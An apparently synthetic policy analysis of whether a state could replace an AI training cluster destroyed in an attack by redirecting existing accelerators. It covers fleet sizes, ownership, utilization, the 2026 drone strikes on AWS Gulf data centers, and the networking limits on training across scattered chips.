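# Redirecting a Nation's Existing AI Accelerators to Replace a Destroyed Training Cluster

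## What a destroyed training cluster leaves to be replaced

A state that loses its largest AI training cluster in an attack could respond by redirecting existing AI accelerators. Waiting for factories to make new chips and for builders to finish a site to hold them would take longer. The state would take over chips already running in commercial clouds, companies' own data centers and the fleets that serve AI products to the public, either by agreement with the owners or by compulsion. It could use the chips where they are or move them elsewhere. The speed of redirection matters to anyone who threatens or fears such an attack, because destroying a cluster that the defender can replace in a month gains the attacker about a month.

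### Accelerators, clusters and fleets

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly the multiplication of large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium. Because these chips differ in speed, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100, about 2 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. By Epoch AI's figures, a newer Nvidia B300 is about 2.5 H100e, and an Amazon Trainium2 is between 0.6 and 0.7. The unit measures only raw arithmetic, not memory or the speed at which chips can pass data to one another, so two groups of chips with the same H100e total can be suited to very different tasks.

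AI developers use accelerators for training, inference and research. In training, the chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, a little at each step. In the largest training runs, many thousands of chips work on one model and must repeatedly combine their results, so one slow link can hold up the whole run. Inference means running a finished model for its users. A single request occupies a small group of chips for seconds or minutes, and the groups need to exchange little with each other. Research consists largely of experiments, most of them far smaller than a full training run, that developers use to find out what is worth building into the next big model.

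A training cluster is a set of accelerators at one site with a network fast enough for them to train one model together. An inference fleet is the stock of accelerators that runs finished models, often spread over many sites. The chips in the two may be identical, and the idea of redirection starts from this overlap. Epoch AI says an AI data center may be used for experiments, training and deployment, and that its buildings may or may not share a network.

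### Strikes, threatened and real

Much of the discussion of AI clusters as targets goes back to a proposal about deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the rival could use it to dominate every other state or lose control of it and endanger them all. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it finished. Once every government understands this, the argument goes, none will risk an open bid for dominance. They called this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

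Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data center or its power plant, then physical attacks on the same targets, then wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They also say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary site.

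To keep a conflict small, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous AI projects from acceptable uses, which would reduce the risk to data centers that only run consumer services. But a strike that followed this advice would leave the defender's inference fleets intact, and the defender could redirect the chips in them to training, making the attack easier to undo.

Intervention against a rival's AI program is now a subject of ordinary defense analysis. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that US policymakers hold an exercise to test when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence. Such intervention could take many forms short of a missile strike.

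The nearest thing to a precedent is Iran's series of attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in 2026, though AI was not the stated reason for them. On March 1, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, drones damaged three facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike close to its Bahrain facility had damaged infrastructure there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The company described structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain facility for its support of US military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings.

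Cloud providers divide each region into "availability zones", groups of data centers meant to fail separately, so that a customer who loses one can carry on in another. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once and impaired one in Bahrain, so the standard recovery plans failed. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reports that AWS confirmed a new disruption in Bahrain in late March after further attacks. In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site, but AWS's public status page did not confirm this, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

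The customers recovered much faster than the buildings. AWS told them to restore their systems from remote backups and send their traffic to Europe, the United States or the Asia-Pacific region. The Dubai-based company Careem was running again from other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. In mid-September the Bahrain region was still effectively offline, and AWS announced it could not restore anything customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones. By then, most customers had set up again in other regions (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

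This is only partly encouraging for redirection. The services that failed in the Gulf were mainly storage, databases and general-purpose computing, which can be split into small pieces and run on spare capacity in other regions. A training job that fills hundreds of thousands of accelerators is unlikely to find that much spare capacity anywhere. The Gulf customers also moved only data and programs, not chips. The lost zone is a separate warning to AI developers about where they keep checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model saved during a training run so that it can resume. If the only checkpoints were in the destroyed buildings, the run would have to start again from the beginning, even with a full set of new accelerators.

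### What counts as replacement

The loosest sense of replacement is equal total computing power, which means the project again has as many H100e at work as before, wherever they are. A stricter sense is an equal training job, in which the project can again use that much computing power to train one model at close to the old speed. The sense that matters most to a rival is probably an equal research pace, in which the program as a whole produces experiments and finished models as fast as it did before the attack.

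A state can replace all the computing power of a destroyed training cluster and still be unable to run as large a training job. Epoch AI's estimates and near-term projections from mid-2026 give about 200,000 H100e for Meta's site at Jeffersonville, Indiana, 170,000 for its site at Kuna, Idaho, 200,000 for Rosemount, Minnesota, and 210,000 for Temple, Texas. They give 250,000 for the cloud company CoreWeave's site at Denton, Texas. Together the five sites come to about 1.03 million H100e, as much as the largest training clusters of late 2026. If a government took over all five to replace such a cluster, its largest training job on any one site would be about a quarter of the old size. A larger job would require engineers to make distant sites work on one model, and Kuna is more than 2,000 kilometers from Jeffersonville.

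How well research recovers depends on what the developer was using its computing for. A developer that was spending most of it on experiments could return to near its old research pace on scattered sites, without a large cluster, but one halfway through its biggest training run could not. The cluster size needed to keep up with rivals also grows over time. The record for the largest AI data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a program that gets its old cluster back after seven months may face a rival with one twice as large.

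### The reference case

The reference case is an attack that destroys the accelerators in a single training cluster of 1 million H100e, which draws roughly 1.1 gigawatts. (If an attack cut only the power, the owner could restart or move the chips.) In today's hardware, the cluster would consist of around 400,000 Nvidia B300 chips or about 1.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

Several sites had reached this scale by November 2026. The three largest by power were as follows, with power for the computing hardware alone:

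| Site | Computing (H100e) | Hardware power | Accelerators | Power per million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | Nvidia, mostly B300 | 809 MW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 851 MW |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,268 MW |

The Abilene figures come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the Memphis figures from its *Colossus 2* (2026), and the Indiana figures from its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). The last column is simple division. A whole site draws more power than its computing hardware does, mainly because of cooling, so Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies the hardware's power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by about 1.4 for most others. At the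 Abilene and Memphis rates, 1 million H100e needs between 1.0 and 1.2 gigawatts, which fits the reference case. With Trainium2 chips, it would need about 1.5 gigawatts. The underlying estimates are rough, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The case may be harsher than a real strike in one respect. Colossus 2 serves three companies, Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI, and a data center of this size can run many jobs at once, so its destruction might not deprive any single project of the full million. Still, training runs are approaching this scale. The Modern War Institute at West Point wrote in June 2026 that a single run could soon need up to a gigawatt. The case also assumes a cluster of American size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, China, has 81,000 H100e.

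Colossus 2 also suggests how long the slower course, building a new site, could take. Land clearing began at the end of February 2025, and the site passed 1.1 million H100e fifteen and a half months later, in mid-June 2026, at an estimated cost of $35.8 billion. That was a fast project, built in peacetime with chips arriving on order. A state under attack might take longer, or it might take less time if it already had a half-finished site elsewhere.

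### The argument for quick replacement

The reasoning behind a fast recovery has four premises.

1. Enough surviving accelerators can be spared.
2. Enough of them can train one model together.
3. Engineers can put them to work within weeks, in place or after a move.
4. The state can obtain them in that time.

If all four are true, a strike costs the defender weeks or months, and not the time that manufacturers need to make new chips.

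The United States has enough chips to replace the lost cluster, since it has several other sites of similar scale, but it is less clear that anyone can spare them. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner firm, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is, including capacity for inference. Redirecting an accelerator would usually take it away from a service in use or a funded research program. If it came from the damaged project's own experiments, the training job would recover but the project's research would slow.

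The replacement accelerators need to be able to train together only if the goal is to run an equal training job again. If the goal is only equal total computing power, they don't, and the argument is much easier to defend. It is also less interesting, because a government that has lost its one large cluster in the middle of a training run will not be much reassured by the country's total computing power.

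All four premises must be true of the same chips. A state could not replace the destroyed cluster with a million accelerators that owners would lend but that cannot train together, or with a well-connected cluster that nobody will release. The delays can also add up. If the state needs three weeks to get control of a site and its engineers then need five more to prepare it, the project loses eight weeks before the first training step.

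Partial success is still useful, however. Suppose the lost cluster needed another 100 days to finish its run and a checkpoint survived elsewhere. A replacement with half the effective speed would need 200 days, and one with a quarter of the speed would need 400. The strike would therefore delay the run by 100 days in the first case and 300 in the second, plus setup time in both. For comparison, Colossus 2 took about 470 days to go from the first land clearing to 1.1 million H100e, even with an existing building to start from.

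## How many accelerators a country has, and what they are doing now

The first premise of the argument for quick replacement is that a state can spare enough surviving accelerators. In late 2026, accelerators totaling about 29 million H100e are probably running in the United States, so the loss in the reference case would be only 3 or 4 percent of the fleet. But nearly all of the surviving chips have an owner and a tenant who is already using them, and the tenant is often another AI lab.

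### Chips sold, running, owned and rented

The broadest count is of chips sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales for five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), mainly from their revenue and average prices. It counts chips from delivery, whether or not anyone has switched them on. By this measure, the world had about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, but fewer were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips spend time with server assemblers, in transit, in storage and in half-finished data halls. If this delay is three months, about 16 million H100e were running at that point, and if it is six months, about 12 million were.

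The missing 4 to 8 million H100e are the nearest thing to a reserve. Taking them would interrupt no service, although it would deprive the buyers who ordered them. They would be hard to use because some are not yet in working servers, some may be in other countries, and all of them need a building with power and cooling. Some owners are also installing their chips faster. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install hardware, and by late 2025 it was doing so "within weeks".

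Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) gives the newest published world total, 20.2 million H100e on March 31, 2026. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, it would have reached 45 million H100e by early December. That is probably a little high, because quarterly sales have grown by only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

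The world total can be checked separately using data center capacity. Epoch AI lists 99 AI data centers with a combined hardware power of 15.7 gigawatts. At the average efficiency of the five largest, about 1.1 million H100e per gigawatt, they would hold 17 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that its list covered 46 percent of the world's running capacity on December 3, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. This implies a world total of about 37 million H100e, with a range of 22 to 57 million, so 40 million is a reasonable round number.

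For redirection, a chip's location matters more than its maker. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If the world total is 40 million H100e, the American share is about 29 million, and the reference case would take about 3.5 percent of it (2 to 6 percent, given the uncertainty in the total). At the end of 2025, replacing the same loss would have taken 9 to 12 percent. But the country's largest cluster has grown along with its fleet, so the lower percentage does not mean the country has become less exposed. The largest site at the end of 2025 had 470,000 H100e, or 4 to 5 percent of the American total. Colossus 2 has since grown to 1.475 million, or about 5 percent.

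Ownership of accelerators is more concentrated than their location. Epoch AI found that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies are often called hyperscalers because few others run data centers on their scale. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This concentration would help a government in one way, because it could reach most of the fleet by talking to five companies.

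That 71 percent is close to the share of chips located in the United States, 72 percent, but the two figures cover different sets of chips. For example, Oracle has accelerators in Batam, Indonesia, and Microsoft uses a site in Portugal where the chips belong to the cloud company Nscale. Chips abroad raise separate legal problems, which are discussed later.

The company using an accelerator often doesn't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the accelerators they depend on, and rent them from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. Microsoft in turn rents some capacity from smaller clouds and provides it to its own customers. A government that took over what it believed were Microsoft's chips could therefore stop an OpenAI experiment running on CoreWeave's hardware. There is no public dataset of how many chips are spare.

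### What the largest labs use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five AI developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
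| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or between 38 and 51 percent of what was running worldwide.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) has much better evidence for some labs than for others. OpenAI's figure is among the firmest, because the company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling as the capacity came online. It then divides the power by what each type of chip draws in a server (1,275 watts for an H100 and 1,833 for a GB200), plus about 14 percent for other computing hardware. The mix matters because a GB200 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100 for 1.4 times the power. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill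 and typical rental prices, and got 1.64 million H100e, which is close to the power-based estimate.

Anthropic disclosed nothing comparable, so the estimate of its computing capacity relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI assumes that about half of that power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which yield about 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 980 for the rest of the fleet. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Fast growth late in the year or cheaper chips might explain the difference.

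To estimate how much computing capacity Google DeepMind uses, Epoch AI starts with Google's whole fleet, about 5 million H100e, and assumes that 69 percent of it was running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research took 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent of the running fleet overall. It calls this "significant guesswork" and gives DeepMind a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e. The estimate for Meta depends on a similar guess about how the company divides its chips between its AI lab and the systems that choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram.

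### What the stricken lab could recover by itself

The simplest source of replacement chips is the lab that lost the cluster, because it already has the right to use its remaining chips and can decide which of its own projects to stop. OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), including training. At that split, each would have had about 870,000 H100e in December 2025.

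A loss of 1 million H100e would have wiped out the entire R&D half and some of the inference fleet, leaving OpenAI with 743,000 H100e. Even if it had shut down ChatGPT and every other product to free them all, it would have been about 260,000 short of replacing the loss. But no single site held 1 million H100e at that time. The same loss would be much easier to absorb at the end of 2026 if the forecasts Epoch AI collected in May are right. They put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by then, or at least 5.5 million H100e at the efficiency of today's largest sites.

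| | OpenAI, Dec 2025 | Anthropic, Dec 2025 | Lab with 5 GW, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet before the attack (H100e) | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 5.5 million |
| Left after losing 1 million | 0.74 million | 0.19 million | 4.5 million |
| Needed from others if the lab gives up half of what is left | 0.63 million | 0.90 million | None |
| Needed from others if the lab gives up everything | 0.26 million | 0.81 million | None |

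Suppose the larger lab also splits its fleet evenly between R&D and inference, and the whole loss falls on R&D. It would have 1.75 million H100e left for R&D and 2.75 million for inference. Replacing the lost million would take 57 percent of the remaining R&D capacity or 36 percent of the inference capacity. Either would be painful, but a determined company could do it without government help. The even split is a 2025 figure, though, and the lab's choices would differ if most of its new chips had gone to serving customers.

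Much of the R&D half is also less urgent. Denain and Wu point out that it includes generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases, as well as experiments and the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to final training runs. A lab that lost its main cluster could therefore stop its experiments and use those chips to finish the final training run, if they can work together on it. Stopping the experiments would hurt the next model a year later.

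A lab does not control all the chips that run its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds, and Epoch AI estimates that serving those customers took roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's computing in 2025. Microsoft may use up to a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI itself has to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. A lab may be unable to move such chips to research, even when it pays for them.

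### What would have to come from others

Once the lab has used all its own chips, the lab or the government has to turn to clouds, companies that run accelerators for their own products, and other developers' inference fleets. These categories overlap heavily. For example, a chip in an Amazon data center that runs inference for an Anthropic customer is part of both a cloud and an inference fleet, so adding up the categories would count it twice.

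Cloud companies already rent out chips, but a large part of their capacity goes to the same few AI developers. Epoch AI's median estimates put Google's cloud business at about 1.7 million running H100e at the end of 2025. About 600,000 of these ran Google's own Gemini models for business customers, and the other 1.1 million served outside customers, with Anthropic among the larger ones. CoreWeave is even more dependent on a few customers, since two of them, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, brought in 65 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI puts CoreWeave's active capacity at 850 megawatts, so if power use is proportional to revenue, all its other customers combined would use only about 300 megawatts.

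Companies that run chips for their own products are a better prospect, at least for a government that cares mainly about AI research. Meta had about 1.7 million running H100e at the end of 2025, and perhaps half of them ran the recommender systems behind Facebook and Instagram. Google used perhaps another 700,000 internally outside DeepMind, for products such as advertising, translation and maps. Together that is about 1.5 million H100e, or 1.5 times the reference case, and both fleets have probably grown since. The estimate is uncertain because Meta's lab may have used between a third and four-fifths of the company's chips. These systems are also very profitable. Meta's advertising business brings in more than $200 billion a year, and the company credits its recommenders with much of its recent growth.

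Rival AI companies have large inference fleets, and each company runs its own as a single service, so a government could easily find and direct them. But it would be taking them from companies it presumably also wants to succeed. If it took 500,000 H100e from Anthropic's customers to restore OpenAI's training run, Anthropic would lose revenue that pays for its own research.

Owners other than the five hyperscalers, Chinese companies and SpaceX held about a fifth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or 4 million H100e. Epoch AI does not break this share down. "Neoclouds", the newer cloud companies that specialize in AI, probably own the largest part. CoreWeave is the biggest, followed by firms such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and there are dozens more. Other owners include businesses that want to keep their data in house, and scientific institutions such as the US national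 laboratories. Projects backed by foreign governments made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, so a good part of this fifth is out of the US government's reach.

A government has to know where chips are before it can redirect them. The public list of sites misses about half of the world's running capacity, and Epoch AI says that many data centers under 100 megawatts may be missing from it. Even for listed sites, it is often secret who uses the chips and what share they use. The owners know what they have, so a government with the legal power to ask them could build its own register. If it started only after an attack, the survey would use up some of the time that redirection is meant to save.

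### A country with a small fleet

China has received about 10 percent of the world's computing power since 2022, which would be roughly 4 million H100e today. Chinese companies own a smaller share, which Epoch AI estimated at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e, excluding smuggled chips. The reference case would have equaled nearly all of that. If the companies' share has held steady, the reference case would now equal about half of what they own, or a quarter of all the chips China has received.

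But China has no known cluster of that size. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100e in early 2026, more than Huawei's site at Horinger. Losing Zhangbei would reduce China's fleet by between 3 and 7 percent, not far from the American figure for Colossus 2. So on chip numbers alone, China could replace its largest sites about as easily as the United States could replace its own, though the training jobs would be much smaller.

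A small country that has most of its chips in one cluster cannot fully replace that cluster with the chips it has left. If it has 300,000 H100e and an attack destroys a cluster of 250,000, it can recover at most a fifth of the loss, and only by stopping every other use of accelerators within its borders. The United Arab Emirates could be close to this position. Epoch AI projected that the Stargate site there, which the Emirati company G42 owns, would reach 250,000 H100e in December 2026. The planned user, OpenAI, could continue its work in the United States, but the Emirates would have very little left to redirect. For such a country, premise 1 is false unless an ally lends it chips.

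A government learns little from the total number of accelerators in the country alone. The share in the largest cluster is more useful, and there must be enough chips outside that cluster for the country to tolerate diverting some of them from their current work.

### What stops when the chips are taken

Consumer services would probably be the first to suffer. OpenAI serves around a billion people with about half of its computing. Before turning anyone away, a company that had to cut inference by a third could give free users a smaller model, tighten usage limits, or make people wait longer at busy times. Most of the public would notice these changes, but few people would be badly hurt by them.

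Business users are more exposed, since many have built the models into their work. They also have fewer alternatives. The hourly price of accelerator time rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. If the state took a million H100e out of this market, prices would rise further for everyone, including customers whose own provider had lost no accelerators.

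Taking accelerators from other domestic labs disrupts their research, which is easy to overlook because no customer complains when an experiment stops. This matters if the purpose of redirection is to keep the country ahead of a foreign rival. Moving a million H100e from one domestic lab's research to another's restores the second lab's capacity but leaves national research about where it was after the attack. A state might still want to make the move if the stricken lab was halfway through a run that nobody else could match.

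A government would most want to protect military and medical work, but public data on these uses are the thinnest. Epoch AI's datasets sort accelerators by designer, owner and lab, but don't show how many hospitals or armies use. According to Bogaart and colleagues, biologists report using language models almost as much as specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. So some medical research depends on the same general-purpose inference fleets as chatbots. Commercial data centers may also have military tenants, as Iran alleged of Amazon's site in Bahrain, so emptying one without checking first could disrupt the country's own military.

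The financial cost depends on whose revenue one counts. The estimates below are for one gigawatt of computing hardware for one month. They are based on figures in Epoch AI's documentation and newsletter, some of which come from company filings.

| Basis | Revenue per month | Hardware power | Revenue per gigawatt-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's total revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $0.67 billion | 0.85 GW | $0.8 billion |
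| Typical long-term rental prices, August 2025 | $1.30–$1.60 per H100e-hour | 1.1 million H100e per GW | $1.0–$1.3 billion |
| Anthropic's sales, end of March 2026 | $2.5 billion | About 1.7 GW | $1.5 billion |
| SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic | $1.25 billion | At least 0.35 GW | At most $3.5 billion |
| SpaceX's lease of 110,000 chips to Google | $0.92 billion | About 0.24 GW | $3.8 billion |

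CoreWeave's average is low partly because it reflects contracts from earlier years, when chips were cheaper to rent. SpaceX's leases date from 2026, when supply was tight, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. The newer prices are probably the better guide to what a displaced customer would pay to get the capacity back. Anthropic's sales figure is its revenue averaged over its whole fleet, including the part used for research. If only half of the fleet served customers, each gigawatt serving them earned about $3 billion a month.

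One million H100e needs about 0.9 gigawatts of hardware power at today's efficiency, so redirecting that many would displace between $0.7 billion and $3.5 billion of revenue a month, or between $4 billion and $21 billion over six months. That is less than the estimated $35.8 billion it cost to build Colossus 2, so a large state could bear the loss in an emergency, whoever ends up paying for it. Revenue is an imperfect measure of the harm, though, because many users would have paid more than they do for the service, and the table leaves out the loss to free users, who pay nothing.

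### Busy chips and spare chips

The obvious objection to redirecting accelerators is that none are idle. Labs are short of them, prices are rising, and someone is already using any chip the state would take.

The evidence on utilization is thin, but it does not show fleets running at full capacity. Epoch AI says that AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. If idle chips accounted for the whole gap, the American fleet would have 6 to 12 million H100e unused at any given moment. The true number is surely much lower, because a chip waiting for data from memory or another chip draws less power than one computing at full speed, but nobody else can use it. The idle time is also scattered, with a few minutes on one server and a few hours on another. This is useful for small experiments but nearly useless for a training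 run that needs hundreds of thousands of chips at once.

The more regular kind of slack comes at night, when people use AI services less. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that it moved servers from inference to research and training when demand fell. Over one 24-hour period, it used 278 servers for inference at the peak and about 227 on average, with eight Nvidia H800 chips in each. On average, about 18 percent of the peak fleet, or some 400 chips, was not needed for inference. This is tiny compared with the reference case, but it shows that one company could move the same hardware between inference and training every day.

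If a lab with 2.75 million H100e of inference capacity could free the same proportion, it would gain the equivalent of about 500,000 H100e running around the clock. But the extra capacity would come at night, so a large training run using it would have to shrink every morning and grow every night. Experiments would fit that schedule much better, so the lab could move them into the night hours and give their daytime chips to the main run. A service with users on every continent would have less capacity to free, because its demand would vary less over the day than DeepSeek's.

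Even if no accelerators were idle, a government could still redirect those whose current uses matter less than the one it wants to restore. Governments have requisitioned trucks and ships on the same basis, and few of those were idle at the time. Companies already transfer busy chips to users who value them more. For example, Epoch AI assumes that SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 1 until May 2026. SpaceX then leased the whole site, with about 280,000 H100e, to a competitor.

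A government would still have to justify putting a national training run ahead of each current use of the chips, and here the objection has some force. Most governments would put the run ahead of advertisements or videos for free users, but whether it should displace a rival lab's best experiments is much less clear. At the end of 2025, computing power outside the five largest labs totaled 6 to 10 million H100e worldwide. If 72 percent of that was in the United States, the country could have drawn on 4 to 7 million H100e without taking any from those labs, which is several times the reference case.

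That margin may not last, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. They probably had 15 to 20 percent of the running total at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, the two labs start at 20 percent and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's stock triples. Their share would reach 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. By then, a government looking for a million H100e would have to take most of them from the labs.

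## Which accelerators can be made to train one model together

The second premise of the argument for quick replacement is that enough surviving accelerators can train one model together. This depends on the network between the chips, how much the chips differ, and whether the training software runs on them. Any of these can rule out a large run, even at a single site.

### What the chips exchange

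In each step of a training run, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and a calculation called the backward pass works out how each parameter should change to reduce the errors. The chips use these suggested changes, called gradients, to update the parameters before the next step. A frontier model is far too big for one chip, so engineers divide the work among many chips, usually by several methods at once.

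With data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups add up their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. This exchange happens only once per step, but it includes a number for every parameter.

Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer of the model among a small group of chips. Each chip computes part of the result, and the group must combine the parts before continuing. The chips are mostly idle while the data travels. This exchange typically happens twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, so a model with 100 layers needs 400 exchanges for each small portion of the batch.

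Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different groups of chips. The first group runs its layers on one portion of the batch, passes the result to the second group and starts on the next portion. Only neighboring groups exchange data, and they exchange little. But some groups are idle at the start and end of every step, while the pipeline fills and empties.

Expert parallelism splits a mixture-of-experts model, a common design for very large models, across chips. The model's layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of them. Because the experts are on different chips, every chip has to send tokens to many others and get the results back, layer after layer. To limit this traffic when training its V3 model, DeepSeek allowed each token to use experts on at most four servers.

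A rough calculation shows which exchanges a slow network can carry. The example is a dense model with 320 billion parameters and 100 layers. Each copy fills 16 servers of eight H100s, with tensor parallelism inside each server and pipeline parallelism between servers. Each chip spends about 10 seconds per step on arithmetic. The table shows how many seconds each exchange would add to a step if the links ran at full speed and the chips did no arithmetic during the exchange.

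| Exchange | Sent per chip per step | Links inside the server (450 GB/s per chip) | Training network (50 GB/s per chip) | Ordinary network (12.5 GB/s for all eight chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 376 GB | 0.8 s | 7.5 s | 240 s |
| Data (gradients) | 10 GB | 0.02 s | 0.2 s | 6.4 s |
| Pipeline | 2 GB | 0.005 s | 0.04 s | 1.4 s |

Tensor parallelism has to stay on the links inside the server, but the training network carries the other two easily, and a step takes about 11 seconds. On the ordinary network a step takes about 19 seconds, so the site would still train at 60 percent of full speed. Many ordinary networks are slower than this because the links between racks carry only a fraction of what the servers could send. If each server gets a quarter of its nominal bandwidth, a step takes 42 seconds and the site trains at just over a quarter of full speed.

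Engineers can overlap much of the gradient exchange with the backward pass, so the real losses for this model would be smaller. A mixture-of-experts model would fare worse because it has many more parameters, and so more gradients to add up, for the same amount of arithmetic. Its chips also have to send tokens to one another.

### Fast links and how far they reach

The links inside the server in this example form a scale-up network, the very fast connections that join accelerators within a server, rack or pod. The scale-out network joins servers or racks across a data center. The table gives the makers' bandwidth figures for some common hardware, counting traffic in both directions, and the number of scale-up groups needed to reach the reference case's 1 million H100e.

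| Hardware | Chips in one scale-up group | Scale-up bandwidth per chip | Scale-out bandwidth per chip | Groups in 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server | 8 | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 125,000 |
| Nvidia B300 server | 8 | 1,800 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 50,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack | 72 | 1,800 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 5,600 |
| Google Ironwood TPU pod | Up to 9,216 | 1,200 GB/s | Much lower than inside the pod | 47 |
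| Amazon Trainium2 server | 16, or 64 in a linked set of four | About 1,280 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 23,000 linked sets |

A larger scale-up group gives engineers more freedom. On eight-GPU servers, a mixture-of-experts model with hundreds of experts has to send tokens over the scale-out network, while a 72-GPU rack can keep much more of that traffic on its internal links. TPU pods have even larger scale-up groups, but each chip connects directly to only six neighbors, so data for a distant chip has to pass through others.

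The larger Nvidia groups took time to become useful for training. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on 72-GPU racks, because the software was immature and the racks were unreliable. That had changed by May 2026, when SpaceX said in its filing to go public, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, a site with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A government should still expect trouble from any hardware that is only a few months old.

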